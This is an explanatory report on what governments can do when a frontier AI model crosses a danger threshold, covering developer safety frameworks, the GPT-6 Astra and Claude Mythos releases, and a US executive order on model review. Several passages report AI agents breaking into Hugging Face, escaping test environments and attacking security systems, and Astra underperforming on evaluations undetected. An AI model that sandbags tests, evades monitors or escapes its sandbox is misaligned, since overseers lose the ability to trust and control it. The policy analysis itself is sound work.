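# What a Government Can Do After Learning That a Frontier AI Model Has Crossed a Danger Threshold

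## What governments are told, and what they might want to do

A frontier model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A few companies build these models, and the leading ones, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are American. Many of the abilities that make the models useful also make them risky. For example, a model that can help a bank find and repair flaws in its software can also help a thief find them. Developers therefore test new models for dangerous capabilities, and some now tell governments or the public when the results pass a threshold they set in advance. A government that receives such a warning may want to delay the model's release, limit who can use it or take it off the market. Whether it can do so depends on what the law allows and how far the model has already spread.

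### Thresholds and safety frameworks

A danger threshold is a level of capability, set by a developer or a government, above which a model could help cause severe harm. Developers publish theirs in safety frameworks, which are company rules on what to test for and what to do when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

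Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines its thresholds as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". Mitigations lower the risk from a model without withdrawing it, for example by making it refuse certain requests. A model over a threshold would therefore be dangerous without its safeguards. The danger when ordinary people use it depends on how well those safeguards work, and a government needs separate evidence about that.

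The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model at the High level until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At the Critical level it also requires such safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. It can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only the goal. OpenAI warned in August 2026 that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, and released the model on 3 September. Astra is the company's first model to meet the definition.

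Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. It crosses CB-2 if it can stand in for the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a novel weapon. Another threshold covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy that they could plausibly commit sabotage with catastrophic results, and the last covers systems that could automate or dramatically speed up research, especially AI research. In September 2026 Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2.

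### How developers test

Developers test for CB-2 with substitute tasks because they cannot have someone build a weapon. Anthropic described one such test in the system card (the document on tests and safeguards published with a new model) for Claude Mythos 5.2, the November 2026 successor to 5.1. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. Participants used the model on one scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another about rare earths. Of the 16 people in the bacteriophage scenario, 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work unaided would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier Anthropic model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic noted "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in the model and concluded that it had not crossed CB-2.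 Mowshowitz, who reviews these documents closely, agreed but objected that Anthropic had not made clear what score would have changed its mind. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment, found that the decision on Mythos 5.1 also rested mostly on tests in which people worked with the model and found its judgement lacking.

A model's ability to carry out cyberattacks is easier to test. Testers can build a copy of a protected network, give the model ordinary hacking tools and see whether it gets in. The result is closer to a yes or no, though a simulated network may lack the staff and alarms that defend a real one.

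Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it, in ways they cannot easily stop. For this risk, testers examine both whether a model could do this and whether it tends to. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, examined how far Mythos 5.2 could carry out AI research, using the model's performance on research tasks, a questionnaire that Anthropic filled in and an interview with a researcher. It found a substantial improvement over the previous version on tasks with checkable answers. It thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but was uncertain.

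In tests of this kind, unlike most of the others, the model may behave differently because someone is testing it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without detection. OpenAI also found Astra generally less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions, so this is evidence that Astra can underperform undetected, not that it tends to. The ability still makes a reassuring test result less reliable.

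Much therefore depends on judgement, and informed people disagree. Anthropic counts its research threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have declared the threshold crossed with Mythos 5.2, and cites a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. But Anthropic's policy measures the pace of progress in AI capabilities and expressly distinguishes that from researchers' productivity, so the estimate settles little until the parties agree on what it measures. Anthropic (2026) conceded in February that ruling out an earlier version of this threshold was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like.

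Companies can also change what they promise to do when a model crosses a threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic at first promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Since February 2026 it has promised to delay only in limited circumstances, chiefly when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model of its own, though it may still choose to pause in others. It argues that if one developer stops while the rest carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It adds that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are good enough. A government might accept that reasoning and still conclude that it cannot leave the response to the company that reports the crossing.

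### How a government finds out

Notice, meaning information that a model has crossed or may have crossed a threshold, can reach a government in five ways.

- A law may require it. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act all impose reporting duties on developers of advanced models. A duty to report incidents may not cover a capability that has yet to harm anyone.
- A developer may agree to share results or give early access. In the United States the usual partner is the Commerce Department's testing centre, known as CAISI until 2026 and CAISSI since.
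- A developer may tell everyone at once. Anthropic, for example, promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in use inside the company poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any it has already analysed in public.
- Government testers may find out for themselves. Once a model is on sale they can try it as any customer could, although they then see it with its safeguards on.
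- A third party may pass on a warning: an outside evaluator, a security researcher, a competitor or an employee.

The route affects how early a government learns the news and how much detail it gets. METR's observations on Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September 2026 and became public on 9 November, the day Anthropic announced the model. A government with an arrangement like METR's would have had nearly seven weeks to act before release, while one that relied on publication would have had none. Anthropic's public risk reports may also omit trade secrets and details that an attacker could exploit, and a defence agency is likely to want the exploitable details most.

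### What it might want

The most modest aim is to gain time for officials to run their own tests or warn people who are exposed. A government might also want the developer to restrict access to vetted users or add a specific mitigation, as Anthropic did with a new filter after a bypass technique prompted US export controls in June 2026. It might want defenders to prepare, for example by having software companies repair flaws or hospitals stock medicines, which may not require an order to the developer. It might go further and want the developer to withdraw a model already in use or halt further training.

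The right choice depends on the danger. Delaying a release by a few weeks can help a lot against cyberattacks, because defenders can use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers have it. Delay helps less against a novel pathogen, because a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than a software patch. If the concern is loss of control, delaying the release may not address it, because the developer's staff and automated systems keep using the model in the meantime.

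### Four states of a model

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) stresses that danger can begin while a model is in use only inside the company that made it. One of its two examples is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. OpenAI later required safeguards for internal work on Astra, including encryption of saved copies, and paused work that did not comply.

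A developer can instead share a model with selected partners. Google did this in October 2026 with Gemini 4 Carbon, which went first to cyber defenders (Constantin, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*). Users reach a hosted model over the internet, while its files stay on the provider's computers. With an open-weight model, anyone can download and run the weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that make the model work.

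One model can be in two of these states at once. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products use the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to all users, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos to do security or biomedical work. An order that names "the model" would apply to both products, and so would affect the defenders a government probably wants to help.

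The same instruction does very different things in each state:

| Instruction | Internal use only | Selected partners | Hosted for the public | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay release | Keeps the model in the company; staff go on using it | Prevents wider release; partners keep access | Too late, except for the next version | Too late |
| Restrict access | Limits which staff and automated agents may use it | Shortens the list of partners | Shuts out chosen users, if the provider can identify them | Does not touch copies already downloaded |
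| Add a mitigation | Can add monitoring and protection against theft | Works if the developer still runs the model | Reaches every user at once | Users can decline it or remove it |
| Withdraw | Ends internal use | Ends partners' access | Ends access quickly, for lawful users as well | Removes only the official download |
| Halt training | Stops work on a stronger version | Same; the current model stays in use | Same; the current model stays in use | Binds the developer; others can train their own copies further |

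What a government can do depends on who holds the model's weights. While they are only on the developer's computers, an order to one company can change what every user can do. Once they are public, the government would have to find and persuade everyone who has a copy, many of them abroad. Theft has the same effect as publication, so a model's security matters to a government even if nobody plans to release it. Withdrawing a model also doesn't undo what users have already obtained. An attack program that someone wrote with a hosted model still works after the model is withdrawn.

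### Being told, asking and compelling

A government that has only been told about a model can do whatever it could already do, but with better information. It can repair its own systems, brief power companies and pay for research.

A government that also has a channel to the developer can ask questions, propose a safeguard or request a delay, and the company may refuse without breaking any law. Companies often have reasons to agree, since they may want government contracts or fear stricter rules later, but that pressure fades when a rival's launch matters more to them.

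A government compels a developer when it gives an order that the developer must obey or face a penalty. A law may let officials demand documents and test results without giving them power over the model itself. A stop order, which is a binding instruction to delay, restrict or withdraw a model, needs more authority than a demand for information.

In the United States, a federal agency can order only what a statute allows. The Supreme Court said in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC*, a 1986 case about telephone regulation, that an agency "literally has no power to act" unless Congress confers that power. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies work, directs courts to set aside agency action that exceeds statutory authority. The president draws some powers directly from the Constitution, but they do not extend to running private industry at will. In 1952 President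 Truman seized the country's steel mills, arguing that this was necessary to supply the Korean War, and the Court ended the seizure because neither Congress nor the Constitution had authorised it.

However serious the danger, an official who wants to stop a model must therefore identify a statute, show that it covers what the developer is doing, and follow its procedure. A company's own finding that its model has crossed a threshold may be good evidence that a statute applies, but the finding has legal consequences only if a statute provides for them. Congress wrote many of the available statutes long before frontier models existed, so a case can depend on whether a word such as "export" covers a model that never leaves the provider's computers.

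## What notice achieves without a power to act

In 2026 two American companies warned of dangerous models before the public could use them, Anthropic in April with Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI in August with GPT-6 Astra. Each company decided who would get its model, when, and with what safeguards. The warnings helped officials and defenders prepare, but most of the protection came from steps the companies took voluntarily.

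### Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The model had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and an attacker with the same tool could have found them too. Anthropic therefore gave access to organisations that could repair widely used software, through Project Glasswing. It also discussed the model's offensive and defensive uses with US officials. Claw Times reported that around 40 organisations had access, some of them within government.

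Officials passed the warning on. That week Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called in the heads of large banks to make sure they knew of the risk. Supporters of notice hope it will work this way. A Treasury secretary can call such a meeting without a new statute, and banks listen to their supervisors.

The repairs depended on access to Mythos Preview. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, ran an early version on its own code and fixed 271 flaws in a single release. An announcement that the model existed would not have located any of those flaws, and Mozilla could have fixed them whether or not the government knew about the model.

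The warning had a longer effect on policy. Executive Order 14409, on federal review of models with these capabilities, came after it. In June the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. An unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Officials were using the capabilities disclosed in April as a standard for another company's model.

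Anthropic kept the most capable version from the public for about two months, then released a safer version in June. Dianne Penn, a head of product at the company, described that launch as "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic itself decided that the safeguards were ready. When the Commerce Department acted against its models later that month, it used export controls, a power that did not depend on the April warning.

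### Astra, from warning to release

OpenAI left a fuller public record. Most of the dates below come from its posts of 7 and 18 August, its *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, and its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| July | After its agents break into Hugging Face, OpenAI pauses some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks |
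| 6 August | In the evening, OpenAI concludes that it cannot rule out a Critical cyber capability in Astra |
| 7 August | OpenAI publishes that conclusion and pauses internal work on Astra that does not meet stricter security rules. A White House official confirms that the company has told the administration |
| 18 August | OpenAI reports that many Astra workloads are still on pause and that its largest planned training run has not started |
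| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large training run for future versions of Astra |
| 1 September | OpenAI confirms that Astra is Critical and judges its safeguards good enough for release |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra to a limited set of organisations and promises it to paying ChatGPT users and outside developers "over the coming days" |
| 10 September | OpenAI and the US government's purchasing agency announce a wider deal for public bodies |
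| 28 September | News breaks that OpenAI has dropped the release of a newer Astra model |

The two-week training pause followed the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra. OpenAI attributed the pause to that incident, so it should not be credited to the warning of 7 August.

Under the stricter security rules that followed the Astra finding, OpenAI had automated systems watch Astra whenever it used tools. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. When a serious alert arrives, OpenAI expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An official who knew only that Astra might be Critical could not have designed these measures, because they depend on how the company's research systems work.

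The decision to release also stayed inside the company. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and the leadership decided, both relying on an internal report about the safeguards. The public system card summarizes that report but omits details that might help an attacker.

### What the government was told, and what it did

The clearest evidence of contact between OpenAI and the government is a White House official's remark to Axios that the company "voluntarily informed the administration of their plans to delay the release". By this account, OpenAI had already decided on the delay when it told the government. On 7 August, OpenAI also promised to work with unnamed "relevant government agencies" on testing the model's capabilities. It mentioned no government request, condition or approval in its posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September.

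Officials may still have asked for something in private. The press reported details of their June request over GPT-5.6, with one report about a memo by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and another relying on an unnamed source. But officials had less reason to ask in August, because OpenAI was already doing what they would have asked for. They also had no finished procedure to follow. Axios reported that the administration had briefed selected companies on a review framework that same week, but that the companies still did not know how long a review would take or who would see their models.

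So Astra is weak evidence that notice is enough. Because the company slowed down voluntarily after warning the government, the case cannot show what officials would have done if it had refused to wait.

### The case for notice alone

Supporters of notice can point to several things a government can do with a warning even if it cannot act on the model. The most urgent is to get software repaired, which depends on how specific the warning is. During testing, Astra found unknown flaws in a widely used browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working attacks on both. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's maintainers but left the product names and attack methods out of its public documents because some systems might still be exposed. Only the private reports could therefore lead to specific repairs.

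A general warning still gives people a reason to install the updates already available to them. ExploitGym tests whether a model can turn 869 known flaws into working attacks. Without its production safeguards, Astra succeeded on 42.4% of them, against 30.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Fixes usually exist for known flaws, so an organisation that puts off updates runs a greater risk once such a model is available. OpenAI's first statement came 27 days before the limited release, which is enough time for a well-run bank to do a lot. A small water utility with one technician can do much less, so a government that wants the utility ready may have to send help as well as a bulletin.

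On the day of the release, OpenAI announced a support programme worth about $1 billion for front-line defenders, with subsidised access, training and technical support, according to ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026). The company chose to fund this programme. Governments could run similar ones with their own budgets, and with early notice they would know when to start.

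Notice can also help bring about new laws. Legislators who know that a company has built a Critical model can argue from a real case, and several American states now require developers to report some risks. News of the Astra warning quickly reached Congress, where the office of Rep. Lieu of California reposted a story about it. But legislatures rarely pass a law in 27 days, so a warning about one model is more likely to shape the rules for a later one, as happened between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6.

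A danger finding also informs buyers, and it can attract them rather than make them more cautious. One week after OpenAI released its first Critical model, the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, agreed to expand public bodies' use of the company's products. The terms in OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) include free licences, half-price usage and extra support for public-sector cyber defenders. This may well be sensible, since a model that finds flaws is useful to the people who must fix them.

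The last argument is about reputation. Once OpenAI had said publicly that Astra might be Critical, anyone could check whether it followed its own framework. Publicity can also reward caution. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk*, suggested that OpenAI might be the first leading developer to slow down over the abilities of its own model, and quoted Boaz Barak, an OpenAI safety researcher who was proud of the decision. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared the staged release with Anthropic's handling of Mythos. If customers and journalists come to expect a staged release, a company that skips it will have to explain why.

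It is hard to tell how much of the restraint came from this pressure. At a security conference earlier in the week of the announcement, OpenAI staff were already describing a slowdown, so some of the caution came before the publicity. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, so the company also had a commercial reason to start with vetted defenders. Its commercial interests were consistent with caution in August, but they may not always be.

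### The case that notice only makes witnesses

Critics object that the company controls every important step, from setting the threshold and running the tests to deciding whether the safeguards work and picking the release date. An official who read OpenAI's confirmation on 1 September and thought the model needed another month had two days to persuade the company to wait. If persuasion failed, the official could not have delayed the release.

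An informed official could have disagreed, first about how dangerous Astra was. OpenAI's experts had it attack a protected browser. It broke a version that lacked some of the usual defences after 29 hours, then the official release after 12 more. Irregular, an outside security company, tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, against 34 for its predecessor, but it solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI rated the model Critical based on all its evidence. A government without its own tests would have little besides the company's judgement to help it weigh these results.

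The safeguards left room for doubt as well. OpenAI tested whether Astra would repeat the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in by giving it very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. That result helped support the release. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to explain how the test related to Astra's training and to add that an absence of failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. To press the company on that point before the release, an official would have had to think of it unprompted.

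The notice also came late for some risks. Constantin pointed out that OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments at least three times in the three weeks before the announcement, in tests where the company had deliberately lowered the safeguards. OpenAI's staff had been testing Astra for days by 7 August, so officials learned of its abilities only after the risk inside the company had begun.

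### Separating the warning from the restraint

Suppose OpenAI had told no one outside the company, apart from reporting the flaws to maintainers, but had otherwise acted the same. It would still have paused the work, strengthened the safeguards and limited the early release. But the White House would not have known in advance, defenders would have lost most of their 27 days, and outsiders could not have compared the company's conduct with its promises.

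Suppose OpenAI had published the same warning on 7 August and released Astra the next day with its old safeguards. Officials could have briefed banks and utilities, asked the company to stop and criticised it when it refused, but attackers would have had the model in the meantime. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra now refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Advance knowledge in Washington would not have produced that improvement.

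By the same test, notice achieved slightly more in the case of Mythos Preview. Anthropic's decision to withhold the model kept it from attackers, and its decision to share it led to the repairs. But the banks' briefing and the yardstick that officials used in June both depended on the government knowing about the model. Notice helped more when others had to respond than when only the developer could act.

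OpenAI also showed restraint in late September, when it dropped the release of a newer Astra model because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope, according to *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (Parks, 2026). The decision is to the company's credit, but again no outsider could have required it.

A government without authority cannot loosen a company's restrictions either. The ordinary version of Astra helps with code review and repairs but refuses to write proof-of-concept attacks, which defenders use to confirm that a flaw is real and to decide what to fix first. In OpenAI's tests, it completed 2.4% of such tasks, while Daybreak Blue, the version for vetted defenders, completed 92%. OpenAI conceded that its limits would block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access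 to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). If officials think a hospital network needs the stronger version at once, they can recommend access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

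## Voluntary review and informal pressure

The US government has tried to turn companies' voluntary cooperation into a regular procedure. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, under which developers may submit their most capable models for review before release. Later that month, before the procedure was ready, officials asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, and the company agreed. The White House says developers remain free to decide. Critics on the left and the right call the result a licensing system that Congress never approved.

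### Executive Order 14409, step by step

In section 3 of his executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), President Trump directed the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security to design a four-step review within 60 days.

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
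2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, makes that determination after consulting other officials. A developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies.
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the date on which it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
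4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30-day period covers only the time before the partners receive the model, so the public may wait longer. The order does not limit how long the partners-only stage can last. It also does not require officials to reach a verdict by the end of the 30 days or authorize them to extend the period.

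The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the NSA's role significant because it puts an intelligence agency in charge of evaluating commercial AI. The NSA knows a lot about cyberattacks, but its involvement makes the process harder to contest. Another firm, Wilson Sonsini (2026), noted that developers can do little to challenge a designation when the record is classified and the order does not define a standard. The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities, so the ability to help design a novel pathogen would not qualify a model for designation.

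To help defenders, the order also requires the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with companies to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. Homeland Security must make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Officials can provide this help without any power over the developer.

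Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Preclearance means official approval before release. Officials therefore cannot use the order to claim licensing power, but they keep their powers under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export controls, against Anthropic. A company could not sue to enforce section 3(c), because the order creates no rights enforceable in court.

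The president gave up little by including the clause. Just Security, a law and policy journal, pointed out that he could not lawfully have imposed licensing without a statute, and that the order does not rely on one.

### The May draft

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version of the order in late May and had invited AI executives to the ceremony. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Trump cancelled the signing after an overnight campaign by technology figures, including Elon Musk, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, and David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Trump told reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it" (SiliconANGLE, *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order*, 2026), and said he did not want to obstruct the US lead over China.

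The most important known change is that the maximum length of government access fell from 90 days in the May draft to 30. Ninety days would have been a heavy burden at the pace of model releases in 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July and began releasing Astra 56 days later, so a full 90-day review would have lasted longer than the gap between them.

The licensing disclaimer did not change. Some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that must approve new medicines before they can be sold, but both texts ruled out that interpretation of the order.

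### The unpublished framework

The agencies met their deadline of 1 August. Two days later a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft. On 4 August the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, went through the text with more than ten companies, including Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) reported that some participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting, so the framework may not have been final.

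The benchmark and its threshold are classified. The framework is unclassified, but the administration planned to show it only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Outsiders therefore depend on what briefing attendees have told journalists.

The fullest account is Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on the day of the meeting. It describes a covered model as a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Read literally, those terms cover more than the cyber capabilities in the order, perhaps including biological weapons, but a company outside the process cannot know whether officials read them that way.

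During the 30-day review, the developer would have to limit its employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log who uses it. These rules could reduce the danger inside the company, but only for that month, and officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Testing a nearly finished model shows more accurately what the public will get, but it leaves little time for changes, and the developer's staff may already have been using the model for weeks.

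Several officials share the review, with no single office in charge. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick led the work in August. If a developer disagrees with one of them, it is unclear who would settle the dispute.

The framework leaves out open-weight models and includes a statement that nothing in it restricts them after release. Review before release is most valuable for these models because nobody can recall them. The usual explanation for the exemption is competition with China, whose developers publish many of the strongest open-weight models. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy as saying that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for those models. His point is a good reason not to expect Chinese developers to take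 part, but it does not explain why American developers are exempt.

The exemption may help American open-weight developers or hurt them. Fortune (2026) reported arguments that companies trying to catch up would face fewer obstacles, but that customers might prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. TechCentral.ie reported that Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, complained that a voluntary framework for closed models alone "concentrates the uncertainty" on a few companies. Officials told industry at the 4 August meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

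In September a coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework's text. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Secrecy also removes the pressure that publication would put on companies, because only insiders can tell whether a developer has followed the framework.

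### How OpenAI came to hold back GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before its planned launch, and Sam Altman discussed it at the White House in early June. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to limit the release. Axios described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. On 24 June Altman spoke to Lutnick, who wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model, though no statute required their approval.

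On 26 June OpenAI released the model to around 20 organisations. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the government had approved each one, and OpenAI had expected a staggered release but not limits this severe. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the arrangement more mildly, calling the organisations partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". The difference matters because a government that only receives a list of customers has less control than one that can remove names from it.

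OpenAI wrote that government review of this kind should not "become the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders. It described the limited preview as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases". Altman called the restriction "bad news" on social media.

Under its safety framework, the company also judged that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, had not reached the Critical level. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but it did not produce a complete working attack by itself. Officials were asking for more caution than the developer's threshold required. They could judge for themselves because they had seen the model in advance. A company that reports only Critical models would not have notified them about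 GPT-5.6.

During the preview, the Commerce Department's testing centre, whose independence is disputed, examined the model, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI then announced a public launch for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. It said it had a green light from US government leaders, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 8 July, quoted a White House official as saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about release "rest entirely with the companies".

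On the day of the launch, Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*). He welcomed government testing "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick" and expected the next round to be smoother. But he did not describe the changes, so it is hard to judge what the 13 days achieved. The changes may have closed a serious gap in the safeguards, or they may have mainly reassured officials who were seeing such a model for only the second or third time.

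### Why a company agrees

Critics stress fear of harsher government action as the explanation. Two weeks before the preview, the Commerce Department had used export controls to force Anthropic's newest models off the market. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner's article for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls that action "an implicit threat for all future frontier AI models".

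The dates support only part of this explanation. OpenAI was already working with the administration on the release before Anthropic withdrew its models, so the export order cannot explain why the talks began. It may explain why OpenAI then accepted terms it had not expected. By late June, the company had seen that officials would act against a leading American developer and could make a product completely unavailable. A preview with 20 partners was a modest restriction by comparison.

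Contracts give officials a second source of influence because the government is a large customer. Since February, Anthropic had been fighting the Defense Department's attempt to label it a supply-chain risk, which can shut a company out of federal work. Conner argues that OpenAI, which signed its own contract for classified systems around the same time, took note of the dispute.

Companies also have motives other than fear for cooperating. OpenAI told its customers that cooperating was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks", and the public release followed within two weeks. Cooperation also gave the company a say in the rules that would govern its next model. A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces". Anthropic was under pressure too and was negotiating over safeguards at the same time, so OpenAI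 had less reason to fear that waiting would hand rivals the market.

These motives are probably strong enough for a delay of a few weeks. If officials asked a company to withdraw its main product for six months, goodwill and the hope of a quick release would matter much less, and the company would weigh the request against what the government could do to it. Informal pressure also works only on companies with something to gain or lose in Washington. Axios' source said China "doesn't care about" the government's good graces.

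### Is it licensing in practice?

People who agree on little else have made this charge. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, described "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Its main complaint was that nobody knew the requirements, and that even the administration did not seem to know what safety standards it would accept. Conner concedes that the export order, the GPT-5.6 preview and the secret framework do not individually create a licensing regime, but argues that together they let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told 高 that the system amounts to "soft compliance" (软合规体系), because a company cannot really refuse once the White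 House sees a national security risk.

The opposing view rests on the law, since OpenAI would have broken no rule by releasing GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, whereas a drug company that sells an unapproved medicine commits an offence. Senator Bernie Sanders agrees with the White House that the order is voluntary, but he regards this as a defect and says the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans". *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, takes a position in between, arguing that section 3(c) rules out an FDA for AI but that the benchmark provides the foundation a mandatory system would need.

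The word "licensing" fits the June episode fairly well. Officials tested the model, took part in deciding who could have it and, by OpenAI's account, signalled when it could go on general sale. But the company lacked the usual protections of a licence applicant, such as published criteria, written reasons for a refusal and a route of appeal. Courts can stop officials from coercing companies into silence, but a company has to be willing to sue, and OpenAI wanted a launch date. The government could not have enforced the request itself. If OpenAI had refused, officials would have had to find a statute that covered the release.

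The evidence since June is weaker. Astra was a more dangerous model by OpenAI's own measure, and OpenAI warned the government about it just after the framework was complete. If the administration were running a consistent licensing system, Astra should have gone through it, but the public record of its release shows no government approval. A private review could still have taken place, because the time between the warning and the limited launch fits within the framework's 30 days. The record therefore shows one clear case of something close to a licence, and outsiders can't tell whether the later, more important case was another.

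### Has any company refused?

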